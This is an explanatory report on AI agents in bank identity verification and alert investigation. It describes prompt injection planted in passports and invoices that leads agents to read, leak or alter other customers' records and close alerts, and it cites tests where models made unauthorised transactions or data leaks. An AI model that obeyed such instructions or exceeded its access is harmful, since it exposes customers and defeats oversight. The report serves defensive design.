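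The DHS figures may not carry over to foreign passports. In an earlier round, the document type, issuing state and even phone model affected accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Detectors also perform poorly on forgeries unlike those they have seen. When Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on unfamiliar AI-generated identity cards, even the strongest accepted more than 25% of them at a setting meant to favour security. A bank shouldn't rely on its agent to judge whether a passport looks real.

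Comparing documents between customers can reveal forgeries that look perfect individually. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, gives an example in *Horizon Scan*, its 2025 report on AI and deepfakes. A bank noticed odd payments at a company and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background in the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the bank had already classed as high-risk. A separate service should compare the documents and return only the result, so that the agent reading one customer's file doesn't need access to everyone else's.

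### Generated faces and synthetic identities

A criminal can also fake the person, using a deepfake or a synthetic identity. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI, often to imitate a real person. A synthetic identity combines real and invented personal details into someone who does not exist. FATF describes one jurisdiction where criminals merged details from stolen identity documents with suspects' own details, then used the results to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

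A false face can reach the bank in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone holds a picture, screen or mask in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image or video into the identity check. *FantasyID* (2025), a dataset for testing forgery detectors, covers the same two routes for documents.

Liveness detection tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Active systems ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse the images. In DHS tests, three of six active systems but only one of twelve passive systems met the department's minimum standard for catching attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real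 people. The best active system, from Identy.io, accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of real people.

These were presentation attacks, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a system would catch an injected video. Other software has to establish where the video came from. FinCEN notes that some products flag webcam plug-ins that can play a recording in place of live video. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends that suppliers invest in detecting injection attacks as well as in liveness checks, and that fraud teams regularly stress-test the whole process.

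Matching the selfie to the passport photograph is the most reliable of these checks. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all its minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that on the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the passport's owner, and that only seven systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level. A bank should ask suppliers for their false match rate among demographically similar people, because an average over random pairs makes impostors look easier to catch than they are. With a good system the risk is still small. Shufti, one of the suppliers, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons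 between similar people, or 0.02%.

Having employees check the images is a weak backup. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of generated faces and finds that untrained people often did little better than chance at spotting high-quality fakes.

Fake video is also hard for people to spot. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and collected 271 real ones. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They could tell the two apart to some extent, although the researchers call the first figure near chance. Viewers wrongly suspected only 24% of the real clips, whereas someone who guessed "fake" half the time would have suspected half of them. At a bank, people with these error rates would miss 47% of fakes and wrongly flag nearly a quarter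 of honest customers.

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine automatic detectors. Each detector's score is how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older collection of fakes, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips.

The researchers used detectors whose training data dated from 2019, so a supplier that retrains its detector every month might do much better. The clips were silent and viewers could not interact with the speaker, whereas a bank can ask the customer to move and can examine the device. But the drop supports FATF's warning that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete, and a supplier's test result from last year is weak evidence of how well its detector will catch this year's fakes.

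FinCEN still recommends live checks, partly because a deepfake's responses may be inconsistent. Criminals may try to avoid the live check by claiming repeated technical problems or asking to switch to another means of communication. An honest customer with an old phone may report the same problems or make the same request, so the bank should offer a different check instead of skipping verification or refusing the customer.

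### Documents that contain instructions

In March 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) demonstrated prompt injection through an identity document at a conference in San Francisco. Its test system had an agent that read uploaded passports and could also use a customer database. A passport containing instructions led the agent to read and write other customers' records, and some of that data appeared on the page showing the result of the check. The team then made 2,600 automated attempts on 13 models to find out which instructions worked most often.

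This was a research set-up, not a breach at a bank. *The New KYC Threat Model* (Simonchik, 2026), a blog post for the identity-checking supplier Incode, makes the same distinction. The result depended on what the test agent could do as well as on the document. An agent with access only to the current applicant's file would have had no other records to reveal.

An agent could do more lasting damage by writing to other customers' records than by reading them. An instruction hidden in one applicant's passport might lead the agent to change another customer's address or risk rating, and investigators who looked only at the applicant's file would find nothing wrong.

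In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov argues that language models should never receive raw documents from customers, and that conventional OCR should do all the reading. Bulatov is the technology chief of a company that sells OCR software, which would benefit from this advice. The advice is still good for passports, because the bank needs only a few fields in known formats, and a field that accepts only a date can't hold an instruction.

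The advice works less well for company records. Conventional software can copy a page describing a holding company's ownership but can't interpret it. If the bank then passes the full text to an agent, the agent also receives any instruction in it. Names and addresses are also free text, and the test of Unit21's product showed that an edited name alone could spoil a later search. TrendAI warns that documents can be dangerous even when the system enforces strict data formats. Such formats reduce the risk, but the bank also has to limit what the agent can do after reading a document.

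### Why each threat needs its own check

A document check looks for signs of forgery, a face check looks for a live person who matches the photograph, and an injection check looks for text addressed to the software. If an attacker defeats one check, the others may not catch the attack.

| What the bank receives | Document check | Face and liveness checks | Check for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
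| A forged passport with the applicant's own photograph | Should catch it | Pass, because a live person matches the photograph | Pass |
| A stolen passport and a generated video of its owner | Pass | Should catch the video | Pass |
| A genuine company record with an instruction in a free-text field | Pass | Do not apply | Should catch it |

A bank can't estimate the share of criminals who will get through by multiplying the error rates of its checks. Suppose its document software accepts 13.79% of fakes and its liveness software accepts 1.7% of attacks. Multiplying the two gives 0.23%. But liveness detection can't stop a criminal who forges a passport with their own photograph and appears on camera themselves, so 13.79% of that group would still get through.

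A successful injection can also undo the other checks, because an agent that writes the summary might leave out the document software's warning. The software should therefore write its results directly to the file, where the agent can read them but not change them.

### What to do with an uncertain document

When the agent has doubts about an identity document, the bank can request another source, verify the document with its issuer or send it to a specialist, depending on the cause of the doubt. The agent should not try to settle the doubt by rereading the same image.

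A new photograph may be enough if the image is blurred, but if the bank doubts the content, it should get new evidence from someone other than the customer. For Brackwater, the bank can download the company's entry from the official register instead of asking the director for a better copy of the certificate.

For an individual in the United States, the second source might be a mobile driving licence, which the issuing state signs digitally and ties to the holder's phone. In September 2026, US regulators confirmed in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* that banks may, but don't have to, accept such credentials to verify identity. A bank must still take any signs of fraud into account.

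Verifying with the issuer means asking the authority whether it issued a document with this number and these details. The bank should find the authority's contact details itself, because a forger can print a false telephone number on a certificate. Even if the authority confirms the details, the bank still has to check who is presenting the document, because a stolen passport that its owner hasn't reported missing will match the issuer's records.

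A specialist should take over when the sources conflict or the issuer can't answer. An examiner who has the physical document can test features that a photograph doesn't capture, such as raised printing and inks that react to ultraviolet light. For a remote check, the examiner needs the original files and the detectors' results as well as the agent's summary.

A document that appears to contain instructions should go to a security specialist first. The bank should stop the agent's work on that file and check which records the agent has read or changed. The text alone doesn't prove that the customer had bad intent, because several people may handle a company record and the customer may not have written it. If the bank concludes that someone used a deepfake and files a suspicious activity report, FinCEN asks it to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" to link the report to FinCEN's alert.

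## Investigating alerts and deciding which ones the agent may close

A customer with genuine documents and a clean news search can still launder money once the account is open. Transaction monitoring should raise an alert when that happens, but most alerts are false alarms. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that false positives in rule-based monitoring often exceed 95%. Investigation teams therefore spend much of their time closing false alerts, and the decision to close an alert is the one a launderer most wants to influence.

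### From the alert to the written record

An investigation of Brackwater's alert has five steps:

1. The agent collects the account's payments, the customer file and any earlier alerts. The $1.9 million is more than nine times the $200,000 a month that Brackwater said it expected.
2. It traces the counterparties, the companies and people on the other side of each payment. It looks up who owns the eleven payers and the foreign account. The bank can see only its own customers' accounts, so the trail usually ends at the next bank.
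3. It compares explanations. If Brackwater really sold a large batch of engines, its account should also contain payments for parts, freight and insurance. If it is passing on someone else's money, there may be little except transfers in and out.
4. An investigator, or the agent if the bank allows it, closes the alert, asks the customer for more information or escalates the case.
5. The agent drafts a record of the reasons, even for a closed alert. If the bank decides to file a suspicious activity report, the agent drafts the narrative too.

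The amounts and dates come from the bank's own ledger, which a customer can't rewrite. The innocent explanation usually comes from the customer.

### Tracing money and finding the relevant records

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents trace money in 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. The cases contain 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum, a public ledger. In each case the agent starts with a few known transfers, 14 on average. It can look up accounts and transactions, and request possible links, such as a sum split among several accounts. After at most 50 rounds it submits the transfers it attributes to the case, and the researchers compare them with labelled records.

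The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which investigated each case once.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Share of submitted transfers that were correct | Share of relevant transfers that the agent submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65.3% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
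| Average of all 24 | 28,800 | 80.8% | 59.7% |

In the three largest cases, the agent submitted fewer than 2% of the relevant transfers, but at least 85% of what it submitted was correct. An investigator who checked only the submitted transfers would have found few mistakes and might have concluded that the work was nearly complete.

In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only one, which the researchers had given it at the start. Some omissions are reasonable. In another case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. A bank should still have ordinary software show investigators any large payments that the agent retrieved but did not mention.

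Fu and colleagues also compared four OpenAI models on Bybit, with three runs each. On average, 87% to 95% of the transfers each model submitted were correct. But GPT-6 Astra kept 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while the other three models kept less than 5%.

These scores are not evidence of how often an agent would wrongly close an alert. The agent knew from the start that it was following stolen funds, so it never had to decide whether anything was wrong. It could also trace money between accounts on a public ledger, which a bank can't do.

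Nie and colleagues tested an assistant on data more like a bank's. They stored about 10,000 invented customers in a graph database, which records links such as shared addresses and payments between accounts. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 200 questions by calling twelve search and analysis functions. The answers ranged from a customer's country of residence to a written summary of the customer's risk.

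| Type of question | Share of the needed information that the assistant retrieved |
|---|---|
| Single facts | 100% |
| Direct links between customers, accounts or payments | 79% |
| Links that take several steps to find | 46% |
| Changes in behaviour over time | 40% |
| Written risk summaries | 65% |

Retrieval also varied with the subject of the question. It was complete for customer profiles but only 8% for transactions, which are the main subject of an alert investigation. The answers nevertheless scored at least 0.83 out of 1 at every level for agreement with what the assistant had retrieved. An answer can match the retrieved information and still be misleading. If the assistant retrieved only three of Brackwater's eleven payers and all three looked respectable, it could describe them accurately and miss the problem.

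The graph still helped, because a comparison system that searched the same data as separate text documents retrieved at most a third of the needed information at any level. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, but a bank should test it separately on transaction questions.

### Judging whether an alert is suspicious

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested a system that decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep it under observation or escalate it. The main dataset contained 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on a real bank's records.

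| Method | Suspicious alerts that it escalated | Escalated alerts that were suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 78% | 18% |
| Statistical model of the payment network | 71% | 46% |
| Language model with only the alert and payments | 60% | 31% |
| Language model that must cite retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 75% | 53% |

A counterfactual check changes a fact or removes a piece of evidence, then runs the agent again. For example, if the agent says it suspects a customer because of transfers to a foreign account, the software removes those transfers. If the agent still gives the same reason, it did not base that reason on the transfers.

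The checks and citations also made the written reasons more reliable. The rate of wrong numbers fell from 11% with the simplest language-model system to 3% with the best one, and the rate of invented bank policies fell from 14% to 2%.

The best language-model system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. Fixed thresholds missed slightly fewer but sent investigators far more false alarms. A bank that lets a language model close alerts may therefore reduce its workload but miss more laundering. Torres and colleagues recommend testing such a system on a bank's past alerts before using it, and keeping human approval afterwards.

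### Drafting the suspicious activity report

US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026). FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, *Co-Investigator AI*, 2025).

Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models' drafts were coherent in simple cases, but in complex ones the models invented interactions and transactions even when the researchers told them to add nothing. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

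The replacement system divides the work among several agents. One identifies the likely type of crime. A planning agent then starts specialist agents for areas such as payment speed or location, and another agent writes the narrative. A separate agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original data. An investigator edits the result.

Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper presents the efficiency rating as a time saving of "around 61%", but that figure is just 3.06 divided by 5. By the same calculation, a rating of 1, the lowest possible, would count as a 20% saving. Nobody timed the work, and the paper doesn't report the number of errors per draft.

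*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy more directly in a system at OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A statistical model scores each customer, and a language model explains the score to analysts. Evaluators rated three language models' explanations of 20 confirmed cases without knowing which model had written each one. The model OCBC chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included misreading the ratio of money in to money out and exaggerating how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally by ten times.

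Simple software can also produce false statements. The monitoring system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) used the same sentence template for findings about specific payments and findings about an overall indicator. For findings about an overall indicator, the template described the alert as based on zero related payments, followed by an empty list. The system now uses different wording for each kind of finding.

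Requiring a source for every claim prevents many of these errors. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes that a draft may call a payment suspicious only if that payment contributed enough to the detection model's score. This would block invented payments, but a real payment can raise the score and still be innocent. A bank should also have software copy names, dates and amounts from the ledger, and require the investigator to open the records behind each accusation. The bank can correct a report later, but the authorities may already have acted on it.

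### Four levels of autonomy

In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advises banks to establish how much they will delegate, what happens if an agent makes a mistake, and who can intervene. For alerts, the answers depend mainly on who makes the final decision.

| What the agent may do | Consequence of an error | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | The investigator works from a false or incomplete file | Yes, if someone notices before the decision; omissions are hard to notice |
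| Recommend a decision | The investigator may adopt a wrong conclusion | Yes, until the investigator acts on it |
| Close with approval | A suspicious alert disappears with a person's signature on it | Partly; staff can reopen the file, but the money may have gone |
| Close alone | The alert disappears without anyone reading it, and the agent may repeat the error on similar cases | Partly, and probably later, because nobody knows there is anything to reverse |

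As in the OCC's risk tiers, the same model can appear in every row.

The difference between recommending and closing with approval can be small in practice. The investigator writes the decision when the agent only recommends, but when the agent closes with approval, it prepares everything and the investigator confirms it. The bank makes agreeing the easier choice if confirming takes one click and disagreeing takes half an hour.

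When an agent closes alerts alone, its mistakes are also hard to detect. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot in real time and that the resulting problems can compound as it keeps acting. Each wrongly closed alert also makes the customer's history look cleaner when the next alert arrives.

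### What happens to 100,000 alerts

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 alerts in a year and 5,000 of them warrant a report. Its agent catches 98% of those 5,000 and correctly closes 80% of the other 95,000.

| | Deserve a report | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes | 100 | 76,000 | 76,100 |
| Agent sends to investigators | 4,900 | 19,000 | 23,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

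At the assumed 98%, only one closure in 761 is wrong, and about one in five of the alerts that reach investigators warrants a report, up from one in twenty. But 98% is a demanding assumption. Torres and colleagues measured 75% for their best system, and at that rate up to 1,250 suspicious alerts could be closed.

The 2% miss rate is also an average over all suspicious alerts, and launderers can make the agent miss theirs more often than that. The next table covers a scenario in which one criminal network is responsible for some of the 5,000 suspicious alerts and learns what kind of case the agent closes.

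| What happens | Suspicious alerts closed | Overall miss rate | Miss rate for the network | Share of closures that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network has 100 alerts, and misses are random | 100 | 2% | About 2% | 99.9% |
| The network has 100 alerts, and the agent closes only those by mistake | 100 | 2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| The network expands to 500 alerts, and the agent closes them all as well as 2% of the others | 590 | 11.8% | 100% | 99.2% |

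The first two rows have the same overall miss rate, but in the second the bank lets all of one network's activity through. When that network expands, misses rise almost sixfold, while the share of correct closures falls by less than one percentage point. A bank that tracks only that share might not react to the extra misses.

Counting alerts can also hide the damage, because a missed $2,000 transfer and a missed $1.9 million transfer count equally. A criminal network that found a reliable way past the checks would use it for its largest sums. The bank should therefore measure misses by value and type of case as well as by number.

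### False explanations without hidden instructions

A launderer can mislead the agent with a false innocent explanation, without giving it any instructions, because the agent's task is to look for innocent explanations.

Suppose Brackwater sends an invoice for engine parts, the payment messages mention the same parts, and the director's reply describes a large order from a group of buyers. The three accounts agree, and none contains a command that a prompt-injection filter could detect. But Brackwater and its accomplices wrote all three, so together they are little better evidence than a single statement. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested stock-trading agents and found that false information changed their decisions 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions.

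The best countermeasure is looking for facts that the customer does not control. A real order leaves traces elsewhere, such as freight charges, customs records or earlier trade between the companies. The agent should record the origin of every fact and treat everything from the customer's side as one source. The bank can then require at least one fact from an independent source before the agent may recommend closing an alert based on the customer's explanation.

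Ordinary software can enforce that requirement using labels that the case system attaches to each document on arrival. If the agent assigned the labels itself, a misleading document could affect them too.

A launderer with many accounts can also learn from the bank's reactions. If an account keeps working after a large transfer, the bank has probably accepted the explanation. A request for documents or a closed account suggests that it has not. Because every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, a launderer can learn more from an agent's decision than from one human analyst's.

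Banks can make this kind of learning harder by comparing explanations across customers, because the same story from several unrelated companies is suspicious even if each version is plausible. They can also send a random sample of alerts to investigators before the agent sees them, so that no type of case is certain to avoid human review. Questions to customers should ask for evidence without revealing which doubt prompted them. Torres and colleagues also advise restricting access to counterfactual results, since a list of facts that would change the agent's decision would help a launderer.

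### How much human approval adds

Human approval helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the agent for good reasons. In aviation and medicine, researchers have found that people tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems, which is known as automation bias. There is little direct evidence on how often alert investigators do the same.

The OCBC system is the closest case. During a month of live use, three full-time analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed as money mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Better scoring probably explains much of the difference. But the analysts had also read the language model's explanations, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better alerts and how much from persuasive explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the explanations may influence analysts' judgement. They also cite a survey in which more than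 90% of non-experts found similar explanations convincing, though this doesn't measure whether the explanations were accurate.

Workload makes the problem worse. In the example of 100,000 alerts, a reviewer would approve an average of 760 correct closures for each wrong one, and so would have little reason to suspect the next one. If each approval took one minute, the 76,100 closures would take about 1,270 hours, which is less than one full-time job of 1,600 hours a year. A bank that budgets for only one reviewer therefore leaves too little time to open the files. At ten minutes each, the closures would take about 12,700 hours, or eight full-time jobs.

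A blind second review keeps the agent from influencing the reviewer. The reviewer receives the original records without the agent's summary or recommendation, and decides before the software shows whether the agent reached the same decision. The reviewer must also be able to search for records the agent did not select. This takes as much work as a full investigation, so a bank would normally reserve it for high-risk closures and a sample of the rest.

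For routine approvals, the agent can present the evidence against closure first and list what it could not find. Torres and colleagues require their model to separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence. For Brackwater, a line saying the account shows no payments for freight would be more useful than a fluent paragraph about the engine trade.

The bank can also test its reviewers by adding cases with known answers to the queue. If reviewers approve 20 of 50 wrong closures, they catch 60% of those errors. On ordinary cases, that would reduce the 100 misses in the example to about 40. Review might help less against a launderer whose false invoice convinces both the agent and the reviewer.

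### Backlogs and analysts' own mistakes

Without an agent, human analysts rarely investigate every alert carefully. At OCBC, the statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. Nie and colleagues cite a case study of a British bank whose older systems produced a backlog of outdated customer profiles and inconsistent escalation decisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may disagree on borderline cases.

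Suppose the bank with 100,000 alerts has 20 investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year and spend 30 minutes on an alert. They can investigate 64,000 alerts. If the other 36,000 are typical, 1,800 of them deserve a report but nobody reads them. Even if the investigators make no mistakes, the bank would miss 18 times as many of these alerts as the agent would at a 98% catch rate.

Delays in reviewing alerts also do harm. US institutions generally have 30 days to file a report after they detect suspicious activity, or 60 if they have not identified a suspect. A launderer may need only a day to move money, as in Brackwater's case, so if an alert waits for weeks, the bank has little chance of stopping the next transfer.

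With the agent, the same team would need 11,950 hours for the 23,900 alerts that remain. That would leave 20,050 hours, or almost 16 minutes to check each alert the agent closed, before subtracting time for writing reports. The bank could therefore clear its backlog and still have people check the closures carefully. But if it cuts the team to the size needed for the 23,900 alerts, it will have no time left for those checks.

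A fair comparison also needs the analysts' miss rate, which many banks don't know because nobody reinvestigates the alerts that analysts close. A blind review of past closures would measure it. If analysts missed 10% of suspicious alerts, an agent that missed 5% would do better on ordinary cases. The bank would still have to test separately how each handles deliberate deception.

### Which alerts the agent may close

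The safest alerts to close automatically are those where every deciding fact comes from records the customer can't influence. A fixed rule can close many of these without a language model. An agent is most useful for interpreting invoices, messages and explanations, which are also the evidence a launderer can influence most. So the share of alerts that an agent can safely close alone is probably much smaller than the 76% in the example.

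| Alert | Most that the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The system raises a second alert about payments that an investigator has already cleared, and nothing has changed | Close alone, if fixed software confirms that the payments are the same |
| A long-standing customer's salary rises because of a bonus similar to last year's, from the same employer | Close with approval; close alone only after strong test results |
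| The innocent explanation depends on an invoice or a reply from the customer | Recommend, with independent evidence |
| Large sums from unfamiliar companies leave within a day, as with Brackwater | Gather evidence and draft; an investigator decides |

Fixed software should assign each alert to a row before the agent reads any text from the customer. Otherwise, a false explanation could move a case into the group that no person checks. The bank should also limit the total value the agent may clear for one customer or a group of linked customers, so that a launderer can't get a large scheme cleared by splitting it into many small, harmless-looking alerts. Under EU law, a person must still intervene if closing an alert would also reduce the checks on the customer.

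## Limiting what manipulated input can make the agent do

Even an agent that only gathers evidence on an alert has to read what the customer sends. If the agent follows an instruction injected into that material, the damage depends on which records and tools it can reach. The bank can restrict access to both in advance with ordinary software.

### Why a warning in the instructions is not a boundary

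A developer can tell an agent not to follow instructions in customer documents, but the model receives this rule in the same text as the documents. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing outside the model enforces the rule the way a database enforces permissions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model may therefore follow an instruction embedded in a document as if the user had given it.

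Training makes models more resistant to injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) describes a method in which developers put untrusted data in its own type of message and train the model on simulated injections, so that it learns to follow only the trusted part. But learned behaviour can fail on text unlike the training examples. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that tests of such defences establish "partial risk reduction, not a general solution". A bank should keep the warning and assume that it will sometimes fail.

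### List every input that an attacker can write

Staff list the inputs by tracing each piece of text that reaches the model back to whoever first wrote it. The list includes more than documents, because customers' words also reach the model through file names, error messages and other agents' summaries.

| Input | Where an outsider's words can sit | What software can do before the agent reads it |
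|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents | Visible text, hidden text, file name, metadata | Rename the file and remove metadata and hidden text |
| Customer profile | Name, address, occupation, stated purpose of the account | Limit length and characters, with allowance for real names |
| Emails, chats and call transcripts | Subject line, body, signature, attachments | Link each message to a sender and separate the attachments |
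| Payment records | Payer's name and payment reference | Supply amounts, dates and account numbers as separate fields |
| Web pages and search results | Page text, hidden text, preview | Remove hidden parts and keep the address |
| Company registers and suppliers' risk profiles | Company names, business descriptions, quoted articles | Label text that the company or a publisher wrote |
| Case notes and the agent's saved memory | Passages copied from any of the above | Keep the original source label on copied text |
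| Replies from tools and other agents | Error messages and summaries that repeat the input | Return fixed error codes and set fields |

The other limits depend on the list because developers will treat any input it omits as trusted, but the list doesn't stop any attack by itself. Maintaining it takes mostly staff time, and it goes out of date whenever someone connects a new tool. If nobody can establish where a field came from, the bank should treat that field as attacker-controlled.

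### Let fixed code build the queries

An agent that writes its own database queries can run any query its login allows. In a safer design, the agent chooses from approved queries, such as "payments on this account between two dates", and supplies only the dates. Fixed code fills in the account number from the case. The database receives the command and the values separately, so a value can't run as a command.

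This would also have prevented the failure that Doyensec found, in which an edited name field changed a web search. It doesn't make the search results safe to read, and the agent can still choose a misleading date range. The code can reduce the second problem by always retrieving at least a minimum period, such as the last twelve months.

The main drawback is that the agent is less flexible. If an agent investigating Brackwater needs to check whether the eleven payers share an address, and no approved query covers that, a human investigator has to run the search. The bank can log these requests and add the common ones to the approved set.

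### Give the agent one case at a time

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its current task requires. The case system can give an alert agent a temporary credential that opens one customer's file and expires when the investigation ends. The database checks the credential on every request.

Suppose one of Brackwater's invoices contains an instruction to collect other customers' details, send them to Brackwater and close the alert. Two agents that use the same language model read the invoice. The first, like the agent in TrendAI's passport demonstration, has access to a customer database. It can query two million records, send messages and close alerts. The second can read Brackwater's file and write a draft for an investigator. The table shows what happens if the model follows the instruction.

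| Aim of the instruction | Agent with broad access | Agent with one file and a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain other customers' details | It can retrieve up to two million records | The database refuses |
| Send them to Brackwater | It sends the message | It has no tool for sending |
| Close the alert | It closes the alert | It can only recommend closure |
| Make Brackwater look innocent | It writes a false summary | It writes a false summary |

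If the model follows such an instruction once in 1,000 readings, both agents have the same chance of failing. A model ten times as resistant would reduce that chance to one in 10,000, but a single success against the first agent could still expose two million people. The second agent can't expose any other customer's record, whichever model it uses.

The last row is the same for both agents. The narrow agent can still leak confidential material from Brackwater's own file into its draft, so notes about suspicious activity reports need separate access controls.

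Narrow access makes it harder to find networks of accounts, which an investigator can often see only by comparing customers. A separate service can compare them and return a short answer, such as "four of the eleven payers share an address". If the agent needs another customer's file, an investigator or a fixed rule should open it. The rule should depend on the bank's ledger, for example on whether the two accounts have exchanged money, because a criminal can name anyone in an invoice.

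### Separate the component that reads from the one that acts

Even within one case, the bank can keep the customer's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a design called CaMeL, which uses two language models and a layer of ordinary software. Applied to Brackwater's alert, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the bank's instructions and the type of alert, but none of the customer's text. It writes a short program that fetches the payments, extracts the goods and amount from each invoice, compares the two and prepares a draft.
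2. Software runs the program. When it reaches an invoice, it passes the text to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The reading model returns the requested values. The software stores them without showing them to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values came from and whether the bank's policy allows their use there. A policy might forbid anything from the investigation notes in a message to the customer.

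An instruction in the invoice can't add a step, such as a search of other accounts, to this program. It can still make the model that reads the invoice return a wrong value, and that value can determine which planned steps the software takes next.

Fixing the plan in advance makes the agent less useful for open-ended investigation. If the investigation might need a search for the payers' owners, the planning model has to include that step before anyone has read the invoices. Someone also has to write the policies, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that designs of this kind assume the policies already exist. In a bank, compliance staff should write them with the developers, because the developers may not know what counts as tipping off.

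The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third received a summary of the database as part of its instructions, treated the planted text as trusted, and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. A bank would create the same weakness if its investigation agent wrote the instructions for the agent that drafts customer messages.

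The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent alone, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). The drop was smaller for stronger models.

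### Restrict the output to set fields with evidence

The bank can require the agent to fill in a form instead of writing a free-text summary, which can carry an injected instruction to the next agent or hide a claim that has no source. For Brackwater, the agent would choose "close", "ask the customer" or "escalate", select its reasons from a list and give the reference number of each relevant payment. For each claim about a document, it would give the page and quote the exact words it relied on.

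Software can then check that the payments belong to the case, the amounts match the ledger and the quoted words appear on the page, and return anything that fails. These checks catch invented payments and limit how hidden text can influence the agent's output, but they still accept a wrong answer of "close" or an exact quotation from a forged invoice.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) compared requiring set fields with giving reading and acting to different agents. It tested both measures on 649 attacks selected because they had worked against a single agent using GPT-5 mini. Of these, 92 (14.18%) still worked with set fields alone, two (0.31%) with separate agents alone, and none with both. New attacks designed for the divided system might succeed more often.

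Forms suit routine findings better than unusual ones, so the agent needs an "other" field for anything the form's options don't cover. A suspicious activity report also needs a narrative. The bank should send both kinds of free text to an investigator and never to another agent as an instruction.

### Require approval for actions that the bank can't undo

A message to a customer can't be recalled, and a payment may be gone within minutes. The agent should therefore only be able to prepare such actions, and software should hold each one until a named person approves it. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text and any change to a record directly from the pending request, because a manipulated agent could describe the action misleadingly.

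Telling the model to ask for permission is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. In some runs, the model received a policy on when to pause for the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
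|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

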